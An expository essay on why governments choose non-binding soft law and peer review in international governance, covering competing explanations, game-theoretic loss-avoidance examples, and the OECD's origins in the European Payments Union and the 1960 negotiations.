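# Why states adopt soft law and peer review in international governance

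## Soft law, peer review and the question of motive

Soft law consists of written commitments that states negotiate and expect one another to follow, but that are not legally binding. Examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which governments from both sides of the Cold War set out principles for security and cooperation in Europe. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, usually precise ones, that a court or another third party interprets or enforces. Governments that adopt soft law often also agree to peer review, in which officials from other states examine a country's policies and usually publish recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked this way since 1961.

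Non-binding agreements have become more common, at least in the United States. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) describes a long decline of the formal treaty there. Treaties were first displaced by executive agreements, which bind the country without a two-thirds Senate vote. Non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both and include many of the most consequential recent deals.

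It is not obvious why governments would want soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, explain the puzzle with two large companies that bargain hard over an important deal, write down the terms and sign them, and then add that no court may enforce them. Companies do sign papers like this on the way to a contract, usually a letter of intent, but they rarely leave the final deal unenforceable. Guzman and Meyer would be surprised to see General Motors buy from its main suppliers on those terms. Yet states routinely make equivalent agreements on matters they care about.

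The weakness of international law makes the use of soft law odder. Treaties lack the coercive enforcement that backs domestic contracts, and the remaining penalties, such as retaliation or a damaged reputation, are limited. Governments that want their promises kept ought therefore to use every device that makes a promise more credible, most obviously calling the text a treaty. Governments that do not want to keep a promise could decline to make it. With soft law, governments make the promise but forgo the credibility that calling it a treaty would add.

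### What makes law soft

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal character of a commitment into three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which the commitment legally binds a state, so that a breach gives the injured party a legal claim. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is the authority states give a court, commission or other body to interpret, monitor or enforce the commitment. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

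TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, is strong on obligation, precision and delegation of authority. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, though most of its commitments are general and no independent body oversees them. Agenda 21, the programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, is long and detailed, but its drafters clearly meant it not to bind, and relatively weak UN agencies oversee it. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise, delegates little and is not binding.

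Abbott and colleagues call an arrangement "soft" if it is weak on one or more of these dimensions. Guzman and Meyer use the word mainly for commitments that do not bind. Their usage is more common, and it is more useful for studying motives because negotiators decide whether to be bound separately from how vaguely to draft. They can propose, resist or trade away binding status, and governments often choose vague wording inside a treaty. Article IV of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, binds members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with due regard to their circumstances. Schott, in *Soft Law's Journey*, finds the same mixture in the Paris Agreement on climate change and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement, which are binding treaties with many provisions that merely encourage or urge. *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, by Gruchalla-Wesierski,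 instead defines soft law by the large discretion it leaves to the party under the obligation. That definition would cause trouble here, because discretion in a text could no longer count as evidence that governments wanted it.

Lawyers decide whether a text binds by asking what its participants intended. In 2026 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, provisionally adopted a definition of non-binding agreements, reproduced in Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect legal effects, for example when a non-binding text helps to interpret a treaty. A clause that declares the agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show intention, but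 Fife (2026) explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that other provisions might contradict it. A text's title does little to settle the question. In a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice looked beyond the label "memorandum of understanding" to the rest of the evidence.

The border between soft law and ordinary politics is less clear. Guzman and Meyer give the example of SALT II, an arms control treaty that President Carter signed with the Soviet Union in 1979 but the United States never ratified. The Reagan administration said it had no plan to ratify the treaty, then announced that the country would comply voluntarily as long as the Soviets did. This commitment could be considered soft law, because the two sides had negotiated the terms, or simply a policy announced by a president.

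### Peer review and surveillance

*Peer Review*, an OECD study by Pagani, defines peer review as the systematic examination and assessment of one state's performance by other states. The ultimate goal is to help the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. Reviews usually carry no penalties. In the reviews that aid donors give one another, for example, the OECD notes that a country faces no sanctions if it ignores the recommendations.

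In the related practice of multilateral surveillance, an international organisation regularly monitors its members' policies and the members discuss the results. The IMF monitors all 191 of its members, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026). The Fund's own terms can be confusing. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the Fund's examination of a single country "bilateral" surveillance and contrasts it with the Fund's reports on the world economy. Both are multilateral surveillance in the broader sense, because the other members join the discussion.

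None of this depends on whether the underlying commitment is legally binding. Raustiala, a legal scholar, treats an agreement's legal form, its monitoring arrangements and the depth of its demands as separate, and actual agreements combine them in most of the possible ways. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention is a binding treaty, and its parties monitor compliance by peer review. In the first round, as the OECD describes it, lead examiners from other countries could open the questioning, every delegation could join in, and the final report could record disagreements. Bonucci and Daniel (2026), in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, count 46 parties, which are now working out a fifth round. The Genocide Convention is also binding but provides for no formal monitoring.

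Governments declined to be bound but agreed to let others inspect them, so both choices need explaining. A government that only wanted to avoid constraints might have refused inspection too. The OECD says that countries learn from one another's successes and failures, that outside recommendations help governments win domestic support for difficult measures, and that no country feels singled out because the reviewers are later reviewed themselves. This may all be true, but a review without penalties is also fairly easy to accept, so acceptance alone proves little about how seriously a government took the commitment.

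### Three explanations and how to test them

According to the problem-solving explanation, states choose soft law because it serves their common goal better than binding rules would. They may not know yet which rule is right and want to be able to change it easily, or their economies may differ so much that a single rule would suit few of them. According to the discretion explanation, governments choose soft law to keep their national discretion, which is their freedom to set their own policies without legal penalty. According to the deadlock explanation, governments disagree about what to do and block each other's binding texts, so they settle for soft law to reach an agreement. Schäfer (2006) argues in *Resolving Deadlock* that this is how the OECD, the IMF and the European Union came to monitor their members' policies.

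Wanting to keep discretion is different from being deadlocked, because governments can agree that none of them wants to be constrained. Schott warns that states may use soft law to obscure a lack of consensus or of willingness to act, as if these were much the same. States may also sign the same declaration for different reasons, one because it wanted to avoid a treaty and another because it could not get one.

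Researchers can often use the negotiating record to distinguish between the explanations. The same kind of evidence matters for the OECD's economic reviews, IMF surveillance, the European Union's employment policy and deficit rules, the reviews on bribery and money laundering, and the AI safety declarations and reporting schemes of 2023 to 2026.

| What to look for | Problem-solving | Discretion | Deadlock |
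|---|---|---|---|
| Was a binding option on the table? | Perhaps, but negotiators judged that it would work worse | Yes, or governments kept it off the agenda | Yes, often in rival versions |
| Who rejected it, and why? | Governments committed to the goal, for practical reasons | Governments that objected to outside control | Each camp, because it opposed the other's content |
| What did supporters of strong action prefer? | The soft form | The binding form | A binding text with their own content; the soft form was second best |
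| What happened once the uncertainty or disagreement ended? | States hardened the rule if uncertainty had been the reason; otherwise it stayed soft | The rule stayed soft | States moved to a binding rule |

The preferences of governments that wanted strong action are probably the most useful evidence of why states chose soft law. Almost any theory would predict that a reluctant government will prefer a soft text, so we learn very little from its preference. If the most ambitious governments also wanted a soft text, that is evidence for the problem-solving explanation.

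Ambitious governments may, however, accept a soft text as part of a trade. Guzman and Meyer expect a state that gives up binding status to be able to get more demanding commitments in return. Researchers can check for such a trade by comparing drafts, because the content should get stricter as the binding clause drops out. If the content got weaker instead, the ambitious governments lost on both points.

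Discretion is harder to distinguish from deadlock, since in both cases a government has refused a binding proposal. The government objected to the substance if it would have signed a binding text with its own preferred content, and to being bound if it would have refused even a treaty that matched its existing policy. Records seldom show this directly, but counter-proposals help. A binding counter-draft suggests the first objection, and a request to strike out "shall" wherever it appears suggests the second.

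Governments that want to protect their discretion also sometimes prefer precise hard law to softer law. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted clear and precise definitions of every offence. Abbott and colleagues read this as an attempt to avoid delegating broad authority to the court, which would have decided what vague definitions meant.

Later events are also useful evidence of motive, but they need careful interpretation. In 1985 governments concluded the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but general, and in 1987 they concluded the Montreal Protocol, which was also binding but much more precise. This sequence fits states that were waiting for better science equally as well as states that disagreed and then settled. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether the evidence or the governments' positions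 changed in those two years. A text that stays soft is also ambiguous, because governments may be protecting their freedom, or the differences between countries that made a common rule unsuitable may remain.

### Later effects and stated reasons

Schäfer argues that an instrument's effects need not be the reason governments chose it. Much writing on soft law infers the motive from the results, reasoning that because officials seem to learn from peer review, governments must have set it up in order to learn. Governments could not know in detail what effects the OECD's surveys or the IMF's consultations would have, but they could be fairly sure that neither would constrain them much.

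It is also a mistake to infer insincerity from failure, since a scheme that achieved nothing may have been an honest attempt. Some effects arrive long after the choice of soft law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and states later turned many of its ideas into a binding covenant, but the covenant is not evidence of what the delegates wanted in 1948. Effects are evidence of motive only if negotiators expected them at the time and preferred the soft form for that reason.

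Official explanations at least date from the right time. The most common is flexibility. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, said that states make increasing use of non-binding agreements "precisely because of the flexibility that they offer". That is surely right, but it fits all three explanations, because flexibility might mean the ability to correct a bad rule, to ignore a good one, or to sign without settling an argument.

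Hard law also offers some flexibility. Parties to the 1963 test ban may withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise their supreme interests. The UN climate convention lets governments take account of national priorities, and many treaties allow a state to leave after giving notice. So if a government says it wanted flexibility but turned down a treaty with clauses like these, its stated reason looks incomplete. This inference is not certain, because leaving a treaty is drastic and public, whereas a government can fall short of a soft commitment quietly and on one point at a time. But in that case the government wanted, in part, to be able to fall short quietly, and it obscured this by calling it flexibility.

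Domestic politics is the other standard reason. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* lists legal and political hurdles at home among the reasons negotiators avoid binding texts, along with wanting to escape international enforcement, needing to act quickly and sometimes wanting secrecy. Guzman and Meyer think others have overstated the domestic hurdles. Most governments face no serious legislative check on the treaties they make. Authoritarian governments have no independent legislature, and in a Westminster system the cabinet controls parliament. Even an American president can choose among a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement approved by a simple majority in both houses, and one that needs no vote. If executive agreements are declining along with treaties, as Bradley and colleagues report, the two-thirds rule cannot fully explain the use of nonbinding texts.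 A government that blames its legislature may be telling the truth, but its claim is more credible if it tried another route first and if partners without the same obstacle were willing to sign something binding.

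## Reasons a state may prefer a promise that does not bind

In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal published one of the standard accounts of how governments choose between hard and soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack 2010) summarises their account, which begins with the advantages of hard law. A binding rule makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences. If a parliament writes the rule into national law, domestic groups can use it against their own government. A court or committee can also work out what the text requires in disputes the negotiators did not foresee. Governments should want hard law most when they have a lot to gain from cooperation and a partner could gain by cheating.

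Hard law also has contracting costs and sovereignty costs. Contracting costs are the time, effort and political trouble of reaching an agreement. Governments bargain harder over a text that others can hold them to, and bargaining is slower still when many countries take part, the facts are unclear, ratification at home is difficult, or some countries stand to gain much more than others. Sovereignty costs are the control a government loses by accepting a binding rule. They may be small, as when a government gives up a policy it never meant to use, or large, as when a foreign tribunal can rule on how it treats its own citizens.

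A government that cannot tell how a rule will work may also prefer to try it in a soft form and learn from the results. Soft law makes compromise easier between countries with different interests, because each can accept wording that it would have fought over in a treaty. Abbott and Snidal think governments sometimes use soft law as a step towards hard law, but that "often it is preferable on its own terms".

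All three explanations of soft law fit this account. Governments that choose it because of uncertainty are trying to solve the problem, those that choose it because of sovereignty costs want discretion, and those that choose it as a compromise may be deadlocked. Contracting costs could be a factor in any of these cases, since a negotiation may take a long time because the subject is technical or because the parties disagree. Most soft agreements offer several of these advantages at once, so we cannot tell from the advantages alone which ones led governments to choose soft law.

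Some of the drawbacks that Abbott and Snidal describe come from delegation alone. A government that fears a foreign court can sign a treaty without one. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that only about half had any provision for resolving disputes. Less than a third of the environmental agreements did. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, gives a lower figure from an earlier survey, in which 20 of 100 treaties had such a provision and 12 of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties. By either count, governments often bind themselves without accepting a court. So a government that refuses even a treaty without a court must object to something other than the court.

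### Agreements that nobody wants to break

Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations for soft law. The simplest is coordination, which applies when no state has a reason to cheat. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, 27 states use the same procedures to inspect ships for compliance with safety and pollution conventions. Once the procedures exist, each state is content to follow them. Competition regulators sign similar memoranda on sharing information.

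When nobody would gain by breaking an agreement, a treaty would work equally well, as Guzman and Meyer admit, so small differences in convenience decide the form. Officials who know the subject can often sign a memorandum themselves. For a binding agreement, American officials first need clearance through a State Department procedure called Circular 175, which brings in other agencies and takes time. Convenience convincingly explains a lot of routine soft law, but it does not explain the agreements that somebody would gain by breaking, where legal form matters most.

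### When punishment costs too much

Governments might not want the heaviest penalties available, even when cheating is tempting. Guzman and Meyer explain this with a mechanism they call loss avoidance. When one company breaks a contract with another, a court usually orders it to pay damages, which move money from one party to the other, so the two together lose nothing. Penalties between states rarely work like this. If Russia broke an arms control treaty with the United States, other governments would trust Russia less, but the United States would gain almost nothing from Russia's damaged reputation. Retaliation is also wasteful, because a state that raises tariffs to punish a trading partner hurts its own economy too.

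A treaty is useful to the parties only when its heavier penalty for violations changes someone's behaviour. The penalty makes no difference if both would have complied anyway, and it is a pure loss if one would violate the agreement whatever its form. Before signing, the parties have to weigh the violations a treaty would prevent against the added loss from punishing those it would not.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose two states expect a 30% chance of a violation under soft law and a 15% chance under hard law. Let *h* be the harm that a violation does to the two of them together, after subtracting whatever the violator gains. Punishing the violation costs them a further 10 under soft law and 100 under hard law, because breaking a treaty does more damage to a state's reputation and provokes more retaliation. Their expected losses are:

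- Soft law: 0.30 × (*h* + 10) = 0.30*h* + 3
- Hard law: 0.15 × (*h* + 100) = 0.15*h* + 15

Soft law is better if 0.30*h* + 3 is less than 0.15*h* + 15, which is true whenever *h* is below 80.

| Harm from a violation (*h*) | Expected loss, soft law | Expected loss, hard law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 18 |
| 80 | 27 | 27 |
| 200 | 63 | 45 |

Loss avoidance therefore favours hard law when a violation would be a disaster, because making one less likely is worth a large sacrifice. The main exception is a treaty that would hardly deter anyone. If hard law reduced the chance of a violation only from 30% to 25%, soft law would be better for any harm below 440. If it reduced the chance to 5%, soft law would be better only for harms below 8. So a government that uses this argument to defend a soft agreement about a grave danger has to believe that a treaty would barely have changed what states did.

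In Guzman's own example, two states are deciding whether to add a tribunal to an environmental agreement, and the best choice also depends on how much the tribunal deters violations. Each state earns 5 if both comply and loses 2 in reputation if there is a violation and the tribunal rules against it. Without a tribunal, the chance of compliance is 50%, so the agreement is worth 2.5 to each state. If the tribunal raises that chance to 60%, the expected payoff falls to 2.2, so the states should leave it out. If it raises the chance to 70%, the payoff rises to 2.9, so they should include it.

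Enforcement may even reduce cooperation. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of individual contracting that coercive penalties crowd out the parties' own enforcement of a bargain. If states reacted similarly, a heavily enforced treaty could lead to more violations than a declaration, and more harmful ones, and soft law would be better regardless of the stakes. But these studies examined individuals, so they are weak evidence of how states would behave.

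Loss avoidance is a weaker explanation of motive because it adds together both sides' losses. Guzman and Meyer assume that states look for the agreement with the greatest joint value and divide the gains through other concessions, which real governments may not manage. A government that expects to be the violator wants discretion, and will prefer soft law at almost any value of *h*, because it would bear the penalty while its partner would suffer the harm. Loss avoidance is a more plausible motive if the likely victims of a violation also preferred soft law.

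States could also avoid most of the waste by agreeing to pay one another money damages. Guzman observes that they almost never do, but does not settle why.

Guzman and Meyer reject the simpler theory that governments choose soft law because they dislike risk. They argue that soft law makes it safer for a state to break its own promise but riskier to rely on everyone else's. They add that a state has thousands of legal commitments, so it can treat the risk of any one much as an investor with a diversified portfolio treats the risk of a single share.

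### Changing a rule by breaking it

Light penalties may also help states replace a bad rule. In effect, the parties let one leading state, or a few, revise the rule for everyone. Guzman and Meyer call this their "delegation theory", although the parties do not give authority to a court or commission.

Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law makes it easier for a state to break a rule openly and invite others to follow. Such a state wants to change the rule, so it announces what it is doing and hopes its partners will copy it or at least accept it, whereas an ordinary cheat hopes they will go on complying. Some writers say that soft law is also easier to amend, but Guzman and Meyer disagree, at least about formal amendment, because a single government can block a change to any text that requires unanimity, whether or not the text is binding.

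The 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, follow non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market, and thought leaving India outside the system itself threatened non-proliferation. It negotiated a nuclear deal with India before going to the group. Many members criticised the deal, but the group accepted it in September 2008.

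Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law for this reason when those states doubt that the current rule will suit future circumstances, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and expect one state or a small like-minded group to lead. Without an obvious leader, several states might each announce a different version of the rule, and cooperation could collapse.

The Indian case shows that a powerful state can change a soft rule in this way, but it is much weaker evidence of why the rule was soft to begin with. The members formed the group because of India's test, so they seem unlikely to have kept its guidelines non-binding in order to let Washington exempt India one day. The change was also not necessarily an improvement. Guzman and Meyer acknowledge that states may accept a revision that leaves them worse off if the leading state makes clear that it will not return to the old rule.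 Smaller members may therefore think that a flexible rule mostly gives discretion to the largest member.

### Non-binding interpretations of binding rules

The fourth mechanism applies when some governments want a demanding treaty rule and others will sign only a vague one. The ambitious governments can accept the vague rule and set up a tribunal or an international organisation to interpret it. Its interpretations bind only the parties to a particular case, if anyone, but they shape what every state expects the rule to mean. Guzman and Meyer call the result "international common law".

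In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice had to decide when a country may use force to defend an ally. The United Nations Charter gave it little guidance. The court decided that the ally must have suffered an armed attack, and that a lesser use of force against it was not enough. The ruling formally settled only that dispute, but any complete discussion of collective self-defence has to address it.

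Something similar could happen in peer review if examiners decide year after year what a loosely worded commitment requires. Governments that set up such a system take a risk, because they cannot fully control whoever interprets the commitments, and burdensome rulings may drive members out.

An ambitious government may support a non-binding body because it knows that reluctant governments would veto a binding one. Its support is then tactical, and does not show that it thought soft law would work better than binding law even if every government were willing to be bound.

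### Demanding promises and wide participation

States mostly comply with international regulatory agreements, and by the mid-1990s several scholars had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this conclusion about enforcement is dangerous. Compliance is often high because governments chose to write into the treaty what they were going to do anyway.

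The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement creates a greater temptation to cheat, so it should need more enforcement. Environmental agreements roughly fit this pattern. In one set of them, the correlation between depth and the extent of enforcement was 0.74. This correlation does not show that enforcement made the deep agreements possible, since governments that were serious about a problem may have chosen both depth and enforcement.

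Raustiala, like Guzman and Meyer, draws nearly the opposite lesson about legal form. All three expect soft law to change behaviour more than hard law in many circumstances, because governments will promise more if the promise does not bind them. Whether they are right depends on how much of a soft promise governments carry out. Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness helps here. Suppose, to take invented figures again, that a country would have cut its pollution by 2% without any agreement. If it signs a treaty requiring a 2% cut, it complies fully, but the treaty has achieved nothing. If it signs a declaration promising 20% and manages 8%, it has not complied, but the declaration may have produced the extra six percentage points. If it manages only 2%, the declaration has achieved nothing either.

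The number of participants matters too. Negotiators can usually make an agreement stricter by leaving out reluctant countries, or bring those countries in by asking for less. A strict agreement among a few countries is enough for some problems, but on climate change the countries outside can undo much of what the members achieve.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for developed countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which is also a treaty. Each party must submit a new national target every five years and report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it.

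The European Union had wanted binding targets in the Paris Agreement, so the soft ones were a concession by ambitious governments to get others to join. The others did not promise much larger emission cuts in return. When governments adopted the agreement, they noted with concern that existing pledges would leave emissions too high to keep warming below 2°C. The concession may still have been sensible, because modest action by all the large emitters can achieve more than strict rules for a minority of them, and the duties to report and to submit new targets are binding. But there is little sign that the European Union would have preferred soft targets if the large emitters had been willing to accept binding ones.

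### Avoiding the legislature

American negotiators in Paris also had to consider the Senate. On the last day of the conference, they insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence about developed countries' emission targets. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, which it had little chance of getting.

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments find informal agreements easier to conclude because they can skip ratification. U.S. administrations have good reason to want to skip it because, as Guzman and Meyer point out, a treaty can sit with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for decades without reaching a vote.

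A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 still requires the executive to tell Congress about every binding agreement within sixty days. For half a century, the executive had no general duty to report non-binding agreements, so a president who wanted to keep a deal quiet had a reason to make it non-binding even when no vote was needed. Congress closed part of this gap in December 2022, when it extended the duty to important non-binding agreements.

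The data usually cited for the domestic explanation are also American. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway find that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements. This trend would be expected if presidents were avoiding Congress, but it could also arise because regulators now do more routine business with their foreign counterparts, as the competition agencies do. Comparisons between countries would be more informative. If legislatures are the obstacle, governments that control their parliaments should have less reason to use non-binding agreements than American presidents do. A marked fall in American non-binding agreements after the change in the reporting law would also suggest that presidents had been using them to avoid oversight.

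Domestic politics can also push governments towards hard law. Raustiala argues that campaigners usually demand a binding agreement because they think it will be more effective and because the process of making one gives them more chances to influence it. Guzman and Meyer doubt that experienced campaigners would keep insisting on a treaty if soft law would get them more, though they concede that newer groups might. A difficult ratification can also help a government show its partners that it is serious.

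A non-binding form does not always keep the legislature out. The United States had essentially written the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines into statute, so Congress had to amend the law before the nuclear deal with India could go ahead. It did so in December 2006.

A government may be committed to the goal it shares with its partners and still choose soft law, because it could not get a binding agreement through its legislature.

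### Disagreement as a reason for soft law

Defenders of soft law in the European Union usually argue that member states' welfare systems are too different for a common rule. Schäfer replies that this confuses the content of a commitment with its form. Differences between countries may call for different policies, but they do not rule out enforcing them.

Negotiators who think that countries need different targets can write them into a binding treaty. The Kyoto Protocol gave developed countries different emission limits and made all of them binding. Members of the World Trade Organization also have their own binding schedules of maximum tariffs.

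Differences between countries may be a good reason to choose soft law when negotiators are also uncertain about what each country should do. They can write a separate binding obligation for each country only if they know which obligation would suit it. They know this fairly well for tariffs but much less well for labour market reform. Individual obligations also take longer to negotiate, and every government will suspect that another got an easier one. Differences alone are not enough to justify soft law, and a government that cites them should be able to explain why individual binding targets would have failed.

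Schäfer's explanation starts from theories of why states delegate power to international bodies. They do so when they broadly agree on policy and mainly worry that someone will later break the bargain. If they disagree on policy, they fear that the body will use its power to help the other side, but they can still agree on a procedure, such as reporting to one another and discussing the results. Each government can then tell its voters that it got something, without having to accept its opponents' policy. Schäfer finds this pattern in the origins of surveillance at the OECD, the IMF and the European Union.

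All three of Schäfer's cases ended in soft law, which limits what they can show. Governments also disagree in negotiations that produce binding treaties and in negotiations that collapse. If disagreement was just as common there, it would not explain why governments chose soft law in these three cases. Downs and colleagues warn of a similar selection problem in inferring from high compliance that enforcement is unnecessary.

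Schäfer himself describes other ways out of a deadlock. Governments can drop the disputed subject, as they did with several issues before the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. They can let a dissenting country opt out, as the Maastricht Treaty did on social policy and monetary union, or give it a long time to adjust. They can also write a binding but vague rule and settle its meaning later, for which Guzman and Meyer's non-binding interpretations are useful. Because disagreement can lead to any of these, deadlock alone does not explain why governments chose soft law over an opt-out or a vague treaty.

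Soft law can also arise without major disagreement, as it did when the competition agencies signed their memoranda. Schäfer's cases do show that soft law can rescue a negotiation, and they seriously challenge the assumption that governments chose it because it worked best. Showing when disagreement leads to soft law would require comparing these cases with equally bitter negotiations that ended in a binding agreement or no agreement.

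### Soft law against existing treaties

In many areas governments already have a treaty, and some of them dislike it, but these theories mostly treat the choice of legal form as if no treaty existed. Lawyers generally describe soft law as a helpful addition to an existing treaty, because it fills in details or prepares the way for a new treaty. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states also use it to weaken hard law. A government that cannot amend a treaty may turn to an organisation where it has more allies, promote a declaration or guidelines there with a different emphasis, and then cite the new text when someone invokes the treaty.

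They expect this most often when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs of a rule. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side favoured the international bodies most sympathetic to it. Weaker states and non-governmental groups use the same tactic against rules that powerful states have agreed on. But those states have larger markets and more staff, and can often divide their opponents by negotiating with them one at a time.

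Such contests can make a treaty less predictable by surrounding it with rival texts. A soft-law body can also lose the informality that made it useful if its standards start to matter in legal disputes. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, for instance, presumes that a national measure is lawful if it conforms to the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body. Because such a standard can help decide a trade dispute, governments have good reason to bargain over it as hard as over a treaty.

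Governments that use soft law in this way would often have preferred a binding text of their own. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to seek harder instruments when they are certain of their interests and have enough support from other countries, and to settle for soft law otherwise. This resembles the deadlock explanation, except that the governments promoting the new text may not want to compromise with the treaty's supporters. Researchers who study only the negotiation of a soft text could easily miss this motive. They would also need to check which binding rules already covered the subject and whether the governments that proposed the soft text had been trying to escape them.

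## The OECD's economic reviews

The OECD replaced the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which European governments set up in 1948 to distribute Marshall Plan aid. The United States had asked the recipients to cooperate permanently when it offered the aid in 1947. The recipients argued at length over each country's share. Schäfer finds the first version of multilateral surveillance in the OEEC's most successful project, the European Payments Union of 1950.

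### Reviews backed by credit

Before the Payments Union, trade within Europe ran through about two hundred bilateral agreements and had stopped growing by 1947, according to the political scientist Oatley. A country could not readily spend money earned from one neighbour in another. The Union combined each member's debts and credits into a single balance with the Union, which was settled partly in gold and partly in credit, up to a quota. Britain had the largest quota, 1,060 million units worth a dollar each. According to Hansard (1950), the record of the British parliament, Britain had to supply the first 210 million of any surplus on credit and received gold for only half of the next part.

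Members in surplus were therefore financing members in deficit, and had a direct interest in how the debtors ran their economies. Every member had to give the Union's Managing Board full information about its policies. When a country was about to run out of credit, the Board recommended what it should do.

West Germany was the first test. By October 1950, when the Board held its first meeting, Germany had used about 54% of its quota. At the German government's request, two independent experts, Per Jacobsson and Alec Cairncross, went to study the problem. By the end of October the deficit had reached 301.5 million units, nearly the whole quota. The experts expected the deficit to grow by another 170 million by the end of January, but thought Germany could balance its payments by spring if it took certain monetary and fiscal measures. The government drew up a programme, and in December the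 Union granted Germany a special credit of 120 million units, repayable by the end of October 1951.

Schäfer writes that the Board had authority to license such credits, but the first annual report of the European Payments Union (1951) shows that governments kept the final decision. The Board only proposed the German credit, and the OEEC's Council approved it.

In February the deficit began to grow alarmingly again, and Germany suspended its liberalisation of imports. The Board thought Germany should restrict other imports too, and pressed the government to speed up the monetary and fiscal measures it had promised in return for the credit. The OEEC's Council postponed its own decisions until Germany had submitted a new import programme for the Board to examine, as the British chancellor, Hugh Gaitskell, told parliament (Hansard, *Germany (Balance of Payments)*). Germany then recovered quickly,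 and by the end of May it had repaid the credit in full, five months early.

The review probably deserves only part of the credit for this, since import controls reduce a deficit directly whatever outside experts advise. But Germany had a strong reason to listen, and the Board's other cases suggest that money mattered. The Board told Greece that it could not recommend further help until Greece had reconsidered its import plans, and it rejected a Turkish request for aid in June 1951. Portugal had a surplus and needed no help. The Board criticised Portugal's tight credit and higher tariffs in January, but the surplus kept growing until April. Britain's surplus worried members with small quotas, but the Board accepted the British explanations after several discussions. Britain's position was never critical, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

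The Board was required to act only in extreme cases, but it chose to examine members' positions at every ordinary meeting. These examinations continued after the Union and the credit it provided had ended.

### The negotiations of 1960

By 1958 the OEEC had largely finished its work. Most members were making their currencies convertible, the Payments Union closed, and the IMF finally took up the role that governments had given it in 1944. The members had also split. Six, including France and West Germany, had formed the European Economic Community, which was building a customs union and had common institutions with authority over its members. Seven others, led by Britain, preferred cooperation between governments and a large free trade area, and formed the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Greece, Iceland, Ireland and Turkey joined neither.

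The split made the OEEC's trade rules a problem. Under its Code of Liberalisation, members had agreed to reduce import quotas in stages and to offer every member the terms they gave the most favoured one. France hoped to escape the second obligation and weaken British influence. Britain complained that the Six were discriminating against everyone else. The United States had supported European cooperation after the war but now wanted an Atlantic organisation in which it would have a say.

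In 1960 the members asked four officials, the "Group of Four", to draft a proposal for a reformed organisation. The proposal had to be acceptable to 20 governments that, in Schäfer's account, disagreed on almost every aspect of it.

| Disputed question | Wanted more | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Binding obligations and delegated authority | Switzerland, Sweden | United States, France |
| Powers over trade and discrimination | EFTA members, United States, Canada | Members of the European Economic Community |
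| The Code of Liberalisation | West Germany, which wanted to keep it | France, which wanted to abolish it |

The governments divided differently on each issue. The United States wanted an organisation that dealt with trade but could not infringe its sovereignty. France and West Germany belonged to the same customs union but disagreed about the Code. No large group of governments wanted the same package, which made a deal harder.

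All the governments could accept the OEEC's practice of examining one another's economies. The Group of Four proposed an annual review at which each country would hear "an informed view on the impact of its policies on its neighbours". The reviews had lost most of their earlier force, because there was no longer any credit to grant or withhold and, as Schäfer observes, without the Code there were no binding goals to check policies against. Governments signed the OECD's founding convention on 14 December 1960. The convention is itself a treaty, but its goals are mostly vague.

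OECD members still used binding rules in some areas. In 1961 they adopted binding codes on capital movements and on payments for services such as insurance. Neither code covered trade in goods, which the Six and the Seven had been fighting about.

### How an economic survey is written

The Economic and Development Review Committee has run the reviews since 1961. All member governments and the European Union have seats on it, and most delegates are economic counsellors who live in Paris. The committee holds about 20 meetings a year, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Economic and Development Review Committee* (2021), and reviews each country roughly every two years.

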